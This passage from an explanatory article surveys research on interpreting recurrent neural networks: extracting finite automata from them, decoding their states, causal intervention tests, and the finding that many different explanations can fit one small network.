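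On a computer they had to round the states to a grid, so they ran the analysis on two grids and compared the results. If the automaton stays the same size on a finer grid, the network is probably equivalent to a finite automaton. If it keeps growing, the network probably is not. They trained networks with two state units on Tomita's original examples:

| Language | Smallest automaton consistent with the data | States found on 200 × 200 grid | States found on 500 × 500 grid |
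|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 341 | 881 |
| 3 | 5 | 272 | 808 |
| 4, once it fitted the data | 4 | 2,052 | 7,248 |
| 4, after more training | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 21 | 7 |
| 6, once it fitted the data | 3 | 7,123 | 39,200 |
| 6, after more training | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 264 | 806 |

The networks for languages 2, 3 and 7 had still not become finite-state after 10,000 passes through the data, although they classified all the training strings correctly. For language 4 the change happened in a single pass that moved the weights by a total distance of only 0.004. Kolen was therefore right that one can't assume a trained network is an automaton, but Blair and Pollack show that one can test it. (The training sets were very small, which left the networks many ways to fit them.)

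Another reply is that useful networks must withstand disturbances. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, described the attractors a recurrent network needs to do this. According to *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, his theorem implies that a network robustly performing an automaton's computation has a separate region for each of the automaton's states, and that each region contains more than isolated points. The observer therefore finds these regions in the network and does not invent them. Casey also concluded that networks with noise in their states can carry out only finite-state computations. *Correction to Proof* concedes that his argument for this was technically incorrect, but Maass and Orponen, in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*, also prove that arbitrarily small amounts of noise reduce such models to the power of finite automata.

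Noise during training can encourage the separation. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020), the states of networks trained with noisy units formed compact clusters without an imposed grid. The researchers restarted a network from different points in one cluster and gave it the same symbol, and it always moved to the same next cluster. This is direct evidence that those networks avoid Kolen's first problem. Das and Mozer build the clustering into the network itself, which learns to restore each state to the nearest discrete one. That makes extraction easier, but the discrete states are partly the designer's choice.

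### Reading automaton states from a network

Another approach starts with a known automaton and looks for its states inside the network. In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) generated about 500 random regular languages (languages that some finite automaton recognises), with minimal automata of up to 14 states. They trained a recurrent network on 1,000 strings for each language, half of them in the language. They then trained a decoder to predict the automaton's current state from the network's state.

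Decoders that divide the network's state space with flat boundaries did as well as more flexible ones. But accuracy on the exact automaton states was generally not very high, and it fell as the automata grew. So Michalenko and colleagues repeatedly merged whichever two automaton states most improved the decoder when combined. After a few mergers, accuracy usually reached 90%.

Some of the mergers are easy to understand. In a language of simple email addresses, the automaton has one state for letters before the @ and another for letters after it. The decoder could not separate these two states well, so the network may use the same states to recognise a run of letters wherever it occurs. In a language of dates, the merged states tended to represent the same position in the string.

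Merging states always makes the decoder's task easier, and if only one state were left, the decoder would always be right. Michalenko and colleagues therefore compared their mergers with random ones, which did clearly worse. They also measured the percentage of cases in which decoding the network's next state gives the same result as decoding its current state and then following the automaton's transition, which is the condition i(N(x)) = T_P(i(x)) from the definition of semantic encoding.

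Any two states of a minimal automaton give different results on some continuation of the string, so a network that is correct on all strings must represent them differently. If the decoder merges two such states, either the network makes mistakes on some strings or it stores the difference in a form the decoder misses.

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent networks to repeat a sequence of symbols. The smallest networks stored each position in the sequence at its own order of magnitude instead of in its own direction in state space, so no linear decoder could isolate one position. Larger networks had linear representations. The small networks' method resembles the base-4 embedding, which also gives the atom at each level its own scale.

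### Networks that solve the same task differently

A correct interpretation of one trained network may not apply to another. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks, with 50 random initializations per condition. One task was to remember the latest signal, +1 or −1, on each of several channels. With N channels, this requires 2ᴺ stable states, the same number needed to store N truth values. The other tasks were comparing two pulses after a delay, generating waves and tracking a position from movements.

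All the networks reached a similar training error. Huang and colleagues then compared their dynamics (how the states move over time), their weights, ignoring the order of the units, and their errors when the trial or the delay was twice as long. The main effects were:

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Errors on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| harder task | more alike | less alike | more alike |
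| training that changes the hidden features more | more alike | less alike | less alike |
| larger network | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| penalty favouring sparse or low-rank weights | more alike | more alike | more alike |

Larger networks have more similar dynamics when the strength of feature learning is kept constant. Without this control, widening the networks can make their dynamics less alike.

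Harder tasks seem to leave fewer ways to compute the answer, which is encouraging for interpretation. But similar dynamics on the training task did not always lead to similar behaviour on longer trials. The measurements also give relative distances between networks, and do not establish how many distinct mechanisms exist.

Other experiments did find distinct mechanisms. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021), networks with identical training settings learned qualitatively different solutions, which fell into a handful of classes. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports the same for networks that produce rhythms, although one group of units kept a similar role across training runs. It concludes that several runs are needed to separate robust features from accidents, which seems right for the other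 studies too.

Ordinary training may also miss some kinds of solution. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method that penalises a new network if its activity is linearly predictable from that of earlier ones. The resulting networks held information in patterns that kept changing, whereas the usual solutions hold it in fixed points. Some did better than the usual solutions under difficult new conditions. An observer who looks only for fixed points, as the theory of supported models suggests doing, would not find the information such a network stores.

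### Changing a state to test what it does

A successful decoder shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. In Funahashi and Nakamura's construction, for example, the output units are the easiest to read but have no influence on later states. To test whether a state carries a symbol that the computation uses, an experimenter can change the state and check whether the behaviour changes as the program predicts.

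The two-unit network for the even/odd program passes this test. Unit v holds the o atoms and unit u holds the e atoms. In the supported model, o(1) is true and contributes 1/16 to v. Subtracting 1/16 from v makes o(1) false. Since u′ = v/4 + 1/4, the next value of u is then 1/64 lower, which is the contribution of e(2). The intervention changes no other atom at that step, as the rule "e(2) if o(1)" predicts. One step later, o(2) becomes true because e(2) is now false.

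Replacing the whole state of a recurrent network that reads strings is equivalent to joining the beginning of one string to the end of another, so it adds nothing to an ordinary test. For example, if an experimenter replaces the one-unit parity network's state after 10 with its state after 00, and the network then reads a 1, it accepts, as the parity automaton predicts. But it would do the same on the string 001. To learn whether part of the state carries a particular symbol, the experimenter has to change that part and leave the rest as it was.

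*Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the general theory behind such experiments, to avoid "just-so" stories about what a network does. Researchers usually run the network on two inputs and copy part of the internal state from one run into the other. They then make the corresponding replacement in a proposed algorithm and compare the outputs. The proportion of matches is called *interchange intervention accuracy*. This test is stronger than decoding because if the network ignores the copied part, its output will stay the same even when the algorithm predicts a change.

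An intervention can still mislead if it puts the network into a state that no input produces. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute about this. Critics argued that such interventions may activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders replied that the resulting explanations still let people predict and control the network.

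### Many explanations for one network

Méloux and colleagues asked whether only one explanation of a network can pass the usual tests. They studied feedforward networks small enough to check exhaustively, beginning with one that had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The result is also relevant to recurrent networks that compute parity, because they have to compute the XOR of their current state and the next input at every step.

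Researchers searched a trained network for parts that compute XOR on their own. They found 85, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each in terms of logic gates, or 45,543 in total. They then took two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where interventions matched them perfectly. They found 159, including matches for both algorithms. In further experiments, widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match under the intervention test.

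These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, since two explanations count as incompatible even if they only place the same algorithm in slightly different sets of units. But some explanations do attribute different algorithms to the same network, and choosing the simplest did not narrow them to one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. For a recurrent network, requiring the same reading of the state to work at every step would probably also rule out some alternatives, though Méloux and colleagues did not test this.

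In some experiments, the interpretations assigned values directly to units. Sutter and colleagues proved that an unrestricted translation can match any algorithm to any network that solves the task, and they tried to learn such translations from data. They also used networks without recurrence, including a small one that receives four items and decides whether the first pair and the second pair are both equal or both unequal. A flexible non-linear translation reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy even on networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

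The test was repeated on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights. The models had to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. With a non-linear translation, the proposed algorithm matched untrained models of every size almost perfectly. It also matched the two smallest trained models to a considerable extent, although neither had learned the task. An untrained model still carries information about its input, and the translation can compute the rest of the algorithm from that information.

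With linear translations, the match with the 410-million-weight model became nearly perfect only towards the end of training, roughly in step with its performance on the task. Restricting the test to linear translations therefore makes it informative, but also excludes the base-4 embedding and codes like those that Csordás and colleagues found in small recurrent networks. A network trained on the even/odd program could still have a code for the program's atoms even if a search found no linear one.

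A sensible test would use a simple decoding, fixed before the decisive experiment. It would then change one atom at a time, including in combinations absent when the decoding was fitted, and repeat the experiment on several trained networks. Passing would be good evidence that part of the state functions as an atom. It would not distinguish between equally simple decodings that make the same predictions, such as two that differ only in consistently swapping the names e and o.

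### Current practice

An exhaustive search is impossible in large language models, so researchers use shortcuts. According to Méloux and colleagues, some estimate how much each component contributes to a behaviour, keep the components that matter most, and interpret them, for example by finding the inputs that activate each one most strongly. Others propose an algorithm and use gradient descent to look for parts of the model's state that match it under intervention. There is no systematic method for choosing which algorithms to try.

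Competing explanations remain a problem in larger networks. Méloux and colleagues examined only the last few layers of one that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 different circuits that each reproduced the output of those layers.

An explanation that helps people predict or control what a network does can be useful even if it is not the only valid one. Extracting the program that the network runs is harder, and so far researchers have done it mainly for small networks and simple languages.
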